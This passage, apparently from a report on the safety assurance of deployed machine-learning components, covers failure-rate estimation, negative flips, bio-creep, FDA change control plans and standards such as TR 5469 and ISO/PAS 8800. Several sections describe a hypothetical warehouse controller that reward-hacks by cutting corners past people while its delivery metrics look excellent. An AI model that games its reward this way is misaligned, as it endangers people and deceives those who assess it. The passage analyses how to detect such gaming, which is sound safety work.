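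In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 cycles, the estimates approached the true failure rates, but more slowly for rare situations. Herd and colleagues then tested the object detector YOLOv12 on photographs taken from cars. The table shows the results for detecting people.

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share detected | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
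| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure is precise but would badly mislead anyone planning to drive in fog at dawn. Herd and colleagues treat the result for those conditions mainly as a reason to collect more data, but 22 cases are already enough to show a serious weakness. Under the method's own model, the true detection rate probably lies between about 10% and 44%. The evidence would be weaker if many of the 22 people appeared in the same few photographs.

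When CUBICS recombined the situations, the estimate was still 65.3%, but the uncertainty was 21 times as high as in the pooled calculation. The new figure included uncertainty about the rare situations and about how often each situation occurs.

With little data, the result depends on the prior. Replacing the even prior with a pessimistic one changed the estimate for fog to 21.7%, and an optimistic one changed it to 28.3%, while the estimate for clear days hardly changed. For trucks in fog at night, the data contained a single case, which the detector missed, and CUBICS estimated a detection rate of 33%. That figure comes mostly from the prior, so engineers should run more tests under these conditions rather than treat it as a measurement.

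Misidentifying the situation also distorts the results. When Herd and colleagues mislabeled clear-day detections as fog detections, the detector appeared better in fog than it was, and even a small share of wrong labels had a visible effect.

CUBICS deals well with data drift that changes only the mix of known situations. But it assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and gives old results the same weight as new ones. If brake wear changed the right answer for some images, years of earlier successes would hide the recent failures. The total also leaves out any situation that nobody has listed. Adding more situations would leave most of them with no data, because 20 yes-or-no conditions already produce about a million combinations.

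### Estimating the risk from moment to moment

A dynamic probabilistic assessment, such as the Bayesian network in the simulated platoon described earlier, recalculates the risk as the system runs. Arshadizadeh and colleagues compared six cases without SafeML's drift check on the traffic-sign model to ten with it.

Without the check, the network accepted misread signs, and "fully safe" could remain the most likely state even when a vehicle was exceeding the true speed limit. With the check, the network received a drift warning in eight of the ten cases. In those eight, the probability of a critical failure of the learned model was between 42% and 54%, compared with 4% in the other two. The model had read the sign correctly in two of the eight, so the vehicle would have switched to the simpler cruise control unnecessarily.

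These percentages help a vehicle choose a response, but they are not measured failure rates. The ten cases produced only four different sets of probabilities, which depended on the drift warning and on whether the vehicle seemed to be within the speed limit. To use a figure such as 54% in a bound, engineers would have to collect many moments when the network gave that figure and check how often the model was wrong.

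### Controllers that keep learning

Reward hacking makes these bounds hard to apply while a controller is still learning. The density-ratio bound requires a limit, G, on how much more frequent any input will become. If the tested controller spent 1% of its time at blind corners, a G of 20 covers later versions that spend up to 20% of their time there. The next update could raise that share to 50%, and testing the old version cannot rule this out.

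Training favours places where the camera misses people, so the frequencies are likely to change for the worse. It can also introduce actions that the tested version never took, such as entering a blind corner at full speed. The density ratio for these actions is infinite, as it was for fog. The total-variation bound still holds, but if most of the controller's behaviour has changed, it may only limit the collision rate to about one per case.

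If the company freezes the policy before the final test, the controller has a fixed failure rate under given conditions, and the 3/n rule applies again. The corner-cutting controller would probably pass a 100-hour test, but it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 hours without a collision. The engineers do not need to know how it exploits the reward, as long as they count collisions instead of deliveries and emergency stops.

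The company must not keep testing controllers until one passes. If it trains 20 controllers that all average one collision per 1,000 hours and tests each for 3,000 hours, the chance that at least one has no collisions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep the overall chance of accepting a bad controller at 5%, each of the 20 would need about 6,000 hours without a collision.

Conditions in the warehouse can still change after engineers freeze the policy. Workers may learn where the vehicles cut corners and start to walk elsewhere, which changes the inputs again. But with the policy frozen, engineers can measure how the frequencies have changed for one known controller and apply the drift bounds to it.

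Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple, fixed safety subsystem prevents most accidents, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the rest of the system keeps learning. They call this only a first approximation, because new behaviour changes the failures that the subsystem has to catch.

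## Retraining and updating a deployed component

When a monitor raises an alarm, the company has to decide whether the component can stay in service while engineers look for the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* mentions switching to a fallback and warning everyone who relies on the model's output. In the warehouse, the vehicles could keep running at very low speed. The long-term response depends on what the engineers find.

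| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor or data pipeline is faulty | Repair it | Clean a smeared lens |
| The model still ranks cases well, but its threshold no longer fits | Recalibrate | The London screening services adjusted their AI system's thresholds |
| Correct answers have changed, or new kinds of input have appeared | Collect new labels and retrain | Heavier pallets lengthen the stopping distance |
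| The model does badly in one condition, and there is too little data to retrain it | Narrow the permitted use | Keep the vehicles out of the foggy cold store |
| No reliable remedy is available in time | Withdraw the component | The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert |

If there are several faults, engineers can replay each one on old labelled data, as described earlier, to estimate which repair would help most.

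### When retraining is the wrong response

Retraining on data from a faulty sensor builds the fault into the model. Suppose the distance sensor on the carriage that needs 1.0 m to stop from 1 m/s starts reading 0.3 m too short. The carriage now brakes when the operator is 1.3 m away, and the staff complain about needless stops. If engineers retrain the model on the new readings with correct labels, it learns to brake only at readings of 0.7 m or less, and the complaints end. When a technician replaces the sensor months later, the carriage does not brake until the operator is 0.7 m away, and it hits the operator at almost 0.8 m/s.

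Labels can also be misleading if the model has influenced them, as in the hospital where successful treatment made correct alerts look like false alarms. More data of the same kind would not solve this.

### New errors in a better model

Even a well-founded update can introduce errors that the old model did not make. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these errors negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse, so:

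new error rate − old error rate = negative flip rate − positive flip rate

When a model is updated, the change in its error rate is the difference between negative flips, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong, and positive flips, where the reverse is true. A company that looks only at the error rate can therefore see a small change and miss many flips of both kinds. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were right on 78.3% of images, yet they gave different results on 10.4%. If the flips were evenly divided, replacing one model with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of images without changing the accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an early neural network, with a far more accurate one still gave a negative flip rate of 3%.

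In the warehouse, negative flips could make the vehicle more dangerous even if the camera model improves. Suppose the vehicle also has a laser scanner at ankle height, which detects everyone standing in the aisle but misses people who lean in from a ladder. Engineers test the old and new camera models on the same 10,000 encounters with people.

| People missed | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
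| By the camera model, standing in the aisle | 38 | 10 |
| By the camera model, leaning in from a ladder | 2 | 15 |
| By the camera model, in total | 40 | 25 |
| By both the camera model and the scanner | 2 | 15 |

The new model makes 15 fewer errors, but the number of people neither device detects rises from 2 to 15. If the new model corrects 28 old misses and adds 13 new ones, all in places where the scanner cannot detect the person either, the negative flip rate is only 0.13%.

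Yan and colleagues reduce negative flips with a training method called focal distillation. It penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, and does so more heavily on training images that the old model classified correctly. When they retrained a network of the same design, the method reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Simply giving more weight to the images that the old model classified correctly reduced the negative flip rate only to 5.72%, and increased it on a second data set.

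A rate of 2.35% is still high for a safety function, and researchers continue to work on the problem, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). After concept drift, engineers also have to correct the old labels before using focal distillation, or the method will preserve answers that are no longer right.

### Forgetting rare conditions

A model can lose an ability if the new training data contain few examples that require it. Training adjusts the same parameters for every task, so fitting recent cases can overwrite what the model learned from older ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

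Say fog occurs in 0.02% of meetings and the camera model misses 1% of people there. The company retrains it on recent recordings, which happen to include almost no fog. The miss rate in fog rises to 50%, while the rate everywhere else falls from 0.0002 to 0.0001. The overall rate is then:

0.9998 × 0.0001 + 0.0002 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0002

This is the same as before, and a test of 10,000 meetings would include only about two in fog. To prevent forgetting, the company can keep old examples of rare conditions in every training set, as long as their labels are still correct.

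### Bio-creep

Quality can also decline slowly over many updates, even if each one passes its test. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. It can happen when researchers compare each new drug only with the latest approved one and accept it if it is worse by no more than a set margin.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. A new version was acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity were each no more than 5 percentage points worse than before and at least one of them was better. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. With an invented starting point of 90%, the true values would be:

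| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| First update | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| Second update | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| Twentieth update | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Each update meets the rule, but after two updates the software is worse on both measures. In the simulation, this kind of decline, called bio-creep, occurred consistently when the approval policy compared each version only with the previous one.

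Comparing each version with the original sets a floor on performance, but it allows later improvements to be lost. If sensitivity has risen from 90% to 95%, a version with 86% could still pass as long as its specificity is higher than the original's. Feng and colleagues therefore require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Their policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period, because a company that tests many updates will eventually approve a bad one by chance. The policy kept bio-creep under control in the simulation.

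The stricter policy can delay good updates. When the proposed versions alternated between better and worse, comparing each one only with the last gave the best average performance.

The guarantee also assumes that the patients and the data source stay the same, although drift may be the reason for the update. If conditions keep changing, a version that looks worse this month may look better next month, so it becomes unclear what counts as a bad approval. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval policies for shifting data.

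### Frozen models, periodic updates and continuous learning

How often a company updates a model determines how much safety evidence it can accumulate.

| | Frozen model | Periodic updates | Continuous learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Remain valid while conditions match the test | Apply to one version | Soon out of date |
| Failure-free hours in service | Accumulate | Start again with each version | Hardly accumulate for any version |
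| Response to drift | None | Delayed until the next update | Fast, if the labels are reliable |
| Evidence that survives a change | Not applicable | Tests of unchanged parts, such as the laser scanner | Tests of unchanged parts and of fixed limits on the model's actions |

By the 3/n rule, 100 vehicles must run for about 3.4 years without a dangerous failure to support a claim of less than one such failure per million hours. If the company updates the model every month, each version runs for only about 73,000 hours across the fleet. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the result shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 24,000 hours.

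Most of an updated model's answers will match the old one's, so assessors may not want to start again from zero. They could instead treat the update like a car's move to a new city and state how confident they are that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. High confidence is difficult to justify without further tests because of negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Cummings warns that seemingly small software changes can have unexpected results and calls for new tests after "meaningful" changes, but says researchers still have to define "meaningful".

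A frozen model avoids the problems of updating, but it will keep giving the old answer after concept drift. For a component whose failure can kill someone, periodic updates with a fixed fallback seem easier to defend than continuous learning, because engineers can at least test each version before they release it.

### Testing and releasing an update

Before release, engineers can run the new version on a fixed regression set of recorded hazardous cases that every version must handle. The warehouse's set might include people on ladders, people crouching behind pallets and people in fog. The pass mark should apply to each case, because an average could hide failures to detect people on ladders. If the new model misses 5% of people on ladders, a set with 50 independent examples of them has a 92% chance of exposing at least one miss. Developers must not train on these cases, or the set will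 become another proxy that a model can satisfy without being safe. They also have to relabel the cases after a change such as a switch to a faster machine.

In shadow operation, the new model receives live images but does not control the vehicle. To compare the two models' error rates, reviewers need to label only the encounters with people in which the models disagree, because the others do not affect the difference. At ten encounters per vehicle per hour, 100 vehicles running 24 hours a day record 168,000 encounters in a week. If the models disagree in 0.3% of them, reviewers have about 500 recordings to check. They would still need a random sample to find people whom both models miss. Shadow operation also does not test how people react to the new model's braking, since the old model is still in control.

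A staged release, sometimes called a canary release, gives the new version control of a few vehicles. If the new version causes one collision per 1,000 hours, five vehicles would have about one collision in their first week, while the whole fleet would have about 17. Counting close passes may reveal the fault before anyone gets hurt. The five vehicles need to cover different conditions, because a trial in bright aisles provides no evidence about dim ones.

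If the update turns out badly, the company can roll it back to the previous version, provided the old model is still compatible with the current cameras and software. After concept drift, the old model may be no safer than the new one, and the vehicles then need a fallback that uses neither.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety. Since December 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how this works for devices with AI.

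A predetermined change control plan lists the specific changes that a manufacturer intends to make to an AI-enabled medical device. It sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each version, and it assesses the risks of the changes separately and together. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, but only if it follows the plan.

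Developers should test each new version on data kept separate from training, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The FDA recommends comparing the new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This protects against bio-creep better than comparing with the last version alone, though it is less strict than comparing with every approved version. If a version fails because of the planned change, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

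The guidance gives hypothetical examples of where the limits lie.

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor that detects instability | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin of the original | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet stated minimum specifications | Use with a thermographic camera, or directly by patients |
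| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining with a different method of determining the correct answers |

The ventilator example is relevant to concept drift because a change in medical practice may force a manufacturer to determine correct answers differently. The plan would then no longer cover the update the device needs.

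Drift can trigger retraining under a plan. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests limiting their range. It asks manufacturers which difficult cases they will test, how they will avoid tuning a model to reused test data, and whether they have a plan for rolling back an update.

The FDA's website lists an August 2025 version of the guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as final, and National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) gives its date as 18 August. The FDA has also drafted a similar policy for all medical devices. Other countries may follow, since an international forum of regulators has finalised a document on how agencies can adopt PCCPs (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

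Most manufacturers do not yet have a plan for updating their devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found one for 28 of the 168 AI devices (16.7%) that the FDA authorised in 2024. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. These figures do not show how many manufacturers have used their plans to release an update.

One published example is Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for the software's manufacturer. The second version adds a neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity measurement is missing, the software falls back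 on the first version.

Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, but both differences could be due to chance. The two versions agreed on 290 patients. These figures imply that the update corrected eight errors and introduced two.

The plan allowed sensitivity and specificity each to fall by up to 10 percentage points compared with the first version, which is a wide margin when sensitivity starts at 41%. It also required sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, so repeated updates could not lower them indefinitely. Among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the predicted value, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases.

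## What standards and regulators require

ISO/IEC TR 5469 names data drift, concept drift and reward hacking, but it is a technical report and contains no requirements, so no component can fail an assessment against it. It describes what engineers do about drift, for example that AI components "are inspected for sources of data drift" and that engineers plan measures where appropriate. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it.

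### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC give an example classification scheme with two scales. The usage level depends on what the AI does in or around the safety function. The last column shows how the levels apply to the warehouse.

| Level | Use of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The camera model that brakes for people |
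| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, but without automatic decisions | A learned monitor that tells technicians about a dirty lens |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A coding agent that writes the braking software |
| B2 | Only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A tool that helps engineers develop a diagnostic display |
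| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The controller that sets the route and speed |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Software on a separate computer that predicts battery wear |

The controller belongs at level C because it changes how often the safety function has to act, which is ISO/IEC's example of this level.

The technology class depends on how far existing functional safety standards can guide the work. These standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, they cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. One component can contain elements of different classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

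At levels A1 to C, a Class II component needs additional requirements, and there is no accepted way to bring a Class III component into use. At level D, existing methods are enough for every class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function.

The scheme allows learning during operation only at level D, so the company would have to train both the camera model and the controller offline. This makes level D attractive, because online updates can help in complex environments, as *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) points out. But to use level D, a company has to show that the AI is separate from the safety functions. If staff stay in a room because software predicts little hydrogen there, the software affects their safety even if it has no connection to the gas alarm.

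### Criticism of the scheme

In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of the German institute for occupational safety criticised a draft of TR 5469. They object that the classes depend only on compliance with functional safety standards, not on the properties of the technology, although TR 5469 exists because those standards do not cover AI. If a new standard explained how to develop neural networks that detect people, the camera model could move from Class II to Class I and still miss the same people in dim aisles.

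Steimers and Bömer also object that the usage levels ignore the risk from the machine as a whole. A camera model that stops a one-tonne vehicle has the same level as one that stops a small cart. They suggest that the risk factors in clause 8 could be a better basis for judging AI technology.

The published text addresses some of this criticism. A note describes the clause 8 factors, such as the complexity of the environment, as highly relevant to the classification. The text also links Class I to properties of the model. Engineers can follow existing standards for a simple model whose parameters they set by hand or can analyse after training, but they need other methods for a network that is too complex to understand.

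The objection about the machine's overall risk seems weaker, because the SIL already reflects that risk and an assessor would consider the SIL alongside the usage level. But ISO/IEC do not explain how a clause 8 factor should change a component's class, so a model whose correct answers change every month could end up in the same class as one whose correct answers never change.

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) criticises how TR 5469 describes the architecture and behaviour of AI subsystems, using adaptive control as an example. Ladkin considers it an open question how engineers can verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical uses.

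### What TR 5469 recommends before and after release

Before release, ISO/IEC want the test data to follow from the hazard analysis. They give four criteria, which the warehouse engineers could apply like this:

1. The data include every hazardous scenario in the analysis, such as a person leaning in from a ladder.
2. For each scenario, they cover all reasonable variations, such as a ladder in a dim aisle.
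3. There are enough cases, and they are varied enough.
4. The model's answers stay the same under small expected variations, such as a slightly darker jacket.

These criteria help only with drift that somebody foresaw. If the hazard analysis left out fog, a data set with no examples of fog could still meet all four.

ISO/IEC also warn that training data added to reduce one risk can affect how the model handles another. After retraining the camera model on images of people on ladders, the company would also need to repeat its tests in dim aisles.

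Standards and regulators recommend field monitoring after release to check whether the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold. Engineers should use reported incidents to add new test scenarios. Since updating safety software is a major undertaking, they should also assess the update procedure from the earliest stages of design.

ISO/IEC set no maximum failure rate. Instead, the company derives one from the goal for the whole system, justifies it, and uses it to calculate how much test data it needs. Even the provision on recording field data applies only "if conditions allow".

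An assessor should also be careful with the definition of concept drift in TR 5469. The definition includes a change in the distribution of the inputs, but in the example that follows it, someone speeds up a machine and the inputs stay the same. A company that relied on the definition might install only an input monitor, which would miss this kind of drift.

The recommendations on monitoring do not cover reward hacking, but ISO/IEC acknowledge that test results are hard to judge reliably for systems trained by reinforcement learning. They suggest, among other things, redesigning the system so that the AI has only the indirect influence of level C. This would change nothing in the warehouse, because the corner-cutting controller is already at level C. The assessor would also have to check how often the controller brings the vehicle close to people.

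### The planned successor, TS 22440

ISO/IEC proposed the technical specification TS 22440 because existing standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt AI in these systems. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements.

The series has three parts. Part 1 sets requirements for use together with functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 gives guidance, according to *Artificial intelligence* from BSI, the British standards body. Part 3 contains examples. BSI says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series.

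The TS 22440 series was unfinished in autumn 2026. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April, and the October paper on hydrogen still described TS 22440 as a committee draft. An assessor can use the drafts to anticipate requirements but cannot yet certify a component against them.

*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), a mailing-list message by Kindermann, describes the direction of the ISO and IEC work. Kindermann, a participant who heads functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, wants AI developers to manage their requirements and configurations and to prove that their concept is valid. Configuration management matters for drift because investigators need to know which version of a model was running when it failed.

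Kindermann thinks a company that uses AI in a safety function today would have to defend that decision after an accident. At some point, a company may instead have to explain why it did not use AI that could have prevented an accident.

### Road vehicles

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that carmakers can use three documents together. ISO 26262 covers hardware and systematic faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers functions that perform inadequately even though nothing has broken, which is a particular problem with cameras and radar. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI and builds on the other two. A broken camera cable would fall under ISO 26262, and a working camera dazzled by low sun would fall under ISO 21448. If the training images included no low sun, ISO/PAS 8800 would apply as well.

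ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers development and deployment and includes requirements for conformity. These requirements bind a carmaker that claims to conform or has agreed to in a contract, but the document is not a law.

The carmaker has to build an assurance argument, which is a safety case for the AI system. One subclause of the ISO document covers the role of quantitative targets, and another covers the design of metrics and thresholds. Their headings suggest that the carmaker works out its own figures.

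*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends that engineers derive safety requirements from weaknesses found in operation as well as from the original hazard analysis. This may be its most useful recommendation for handling drift after release. For example, if cars repeatedly missed cyclists in a new kind of reflective clothing, the carmaker would write a new safety requirement as well as retrain the model.

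*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a runtime monitor as evidence for the clauses on operational monitoring. The monitor's logs link each safety goal to a formal rule and to the monitor's decisions on the road. An assessor could use them to check whether the monitor responded to an unfamiliar input, but the logs alone would not show a wrong answer that broke none of the rules.

ISO 21448 also calls for field monitoring, so that carmakers can find hazards they did not know about at release. Carmakers choose their own acceptance criteria.

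UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, ties monitoring more closely to the safety case. It uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose the warehouse company's safety case claims that fog occurs in fewer than 0.1% of meetings. If the vehicles record fog in 0.3% of meetings, the claim is false and the company has to revise the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. Such an indicator can reveal data drift before an accident. UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and the manufacturer sets the thresholds.

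A planned international standard may go further. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reports that Chinese and American experts are leading a project to turn general AI safety principles for cars into measurable limits. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that autonomous driving may have at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems and driving situations.

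Dividing the allowance by situation would make the effect of data drift visible. Suppose a car spends 1% of its time in fog and fails there once every 100 hours:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 failures per hour

Failures in fog alone would then reach the limit. If fog became three times as common, the car's failure rate would be three times the limit, even if it never failed in clear weather.

The limit is also high enough to check by testing. By the 3/n rule, if 100 cars each drove for 300 hours without a failure, that would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is within the limit. The limit is ten times the highest rate in the SIL 1 range, but the comparison is rough because a failure of the driving system need not be dangerous if another system stops the car.

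### Aviation and machinery

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. In its 2024 concept paper, which is guidance, EASA had already said it expects applicants to define the conditions in which a learned component may operate, monitor whether the inputs stay within them, and record data for safety assessment in service. These steps address data drift fairly directly. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it does not cover the main source of reward hacking in controllers.

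EU Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to have an outside body assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The wording is unclear about whether a model counts if its developers freeze it before sale.

Machines of this kind must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. The regulation also requires their software-based safety systems to record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for one year. The records would help investigators find out whether the camera model received an unfamiliar image before a collision. To identify concept drift, investigators would also need records of changes to the machine, such as a new speed or load.

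### The EU AI Act and management systems

The EU AI Act places binding duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many safety components:

- **Accuracy.** A system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy and how it measured it.
- **Feedback loops.** If a system continues to learn in use, the provider must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs.
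- **Post-market monitoring.** The provider must actively collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life. It must also report serious incidents.

The duty on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn. It therefore does not cover a frozen hospital model, even though such a model can change the outcomes it predicts when doctors treat the patients it flags. The provider would have to deal with that problem through monitoring.

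The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 for AI safety components in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Manufacturers therefore need to check the current legal text for the date that applies to their product.

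Providers must also have a documented quality management system, but the Act does not describe one in detail. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that BSI published BS EN 18286:2026 to fill this gap. The standard gives companies a way to show that they meet this duty.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, lists model drift as a source of risk but governs an organisation's processes. A certificate for a management system therefore gives little information about a particular model. A company could review drift every quarter under a well-run procedure and still operate a vehicle that fails to detect 1 person in 480.

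### Medical devices

The FDA is looking for better ways to measure AI devices after their release. It has asked for input on how organisations evaluate devices in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, the head of the healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI, announced an FDA contract to help develop a method for evaluating how medical devices perform over time where clinicians use them. ECRI (2026) issued its own announcement on 3 December. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value. The contract has so far created no new duty for manufacturers or hospitals.

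ECRI has also expanded its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI and has begun to receive reports. Reports and measurements can reveal different problems. A nurse may report an alert that goes off all day, but nobody in a clinic can report a cancer that both the AI system and the radiologist missed. In the Swiss study of breast screening, researchers discovered the AI system's weakness on Philips images by comparing its results on different scanners with later diagnoses.

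Checking whether a device's performance has declined requires a reliable baseline, which many AI medical devices lack. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) searched for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Devices without such trials may still work well, but a hospital can't tell whether a device's effect on patients has declined if nobody measured that effect at the start.

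Schabacker advised hospitals to decide, before they buy a device, who may override it, suspend it across a unit and return it to service. He also doubted that human review gives much protection unless hospitals check that it works. Health Data Management gives the example of a clinician who glances at an X-ray after the AI system has interpreted it. A hospital could test the review by measuring how many of the system's serious errors clinicians catch.

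### Who sets the limits

The table compares the main documents by their legal force, the duties most relevant to drift after release, and who decides how much error is acceptable.

| Document | Binding? | Duty or advice after release | Limit on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | No | Monitor performance and learn from incidents | Company derives it from the system's goal |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | By contract or claim of conformity | Turn weaknesses found in use into requirements | Carmaker appears to set it |
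| ISO 21448 | By contract or claim of conformity | Look for unknown hazards in the field | Carmaker sets it |
| UL 4600 | By contract or claim of conformity | Track safety performance indicators | Manufacturer sets it |
| Planned automotive standard | Not yet | Monitor operation | One failure per 10,000 hours |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from January 2027 | Record safety-related decisions | No figure |
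| EU AI Act | Yes, from the applicable date | Monitor performance and report serious incidents | Provider declares accuracy |

IEC 61508 sets numerical ranges through its safety integrity levels (SILs), but these apply to a whole safety function. For a warehouse vehicle that uses a camera model to brake, they limit how often the vehicle may fail to brake. They don't specify how much the images may change before the company has to stop using the model.

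Letting manufacturers set their own thresholds is partly justified, because the same change can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. But it also lets a company choose a threshold that its product already meets. An assessor can guard against this by asking for the threshold and the reasons for it before seeing the test results.

Reward hacking gets much less attention than drift. TR 5469 names it, but the EU AI Act and the Machinery Regulation do not. No heading in the first twelve clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 mentions it either, and the detailed method in those clauses for deriving AI safety requirements is for supervised learning, which uses labels instead of rewards.

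A company may meet its general duties without detecting reward hacking. The corner-cutting vehicle delivers pallets inside the warehouse, so it stays within its defined task and movement space. If the company declares the controller's performance in deliveries per hour, the figure will be excellent, and post-market monitoring based on deliveries and emergency stops will also show good performance. An assessor would have to ask which harms the reward leaves out and how the company counts them.
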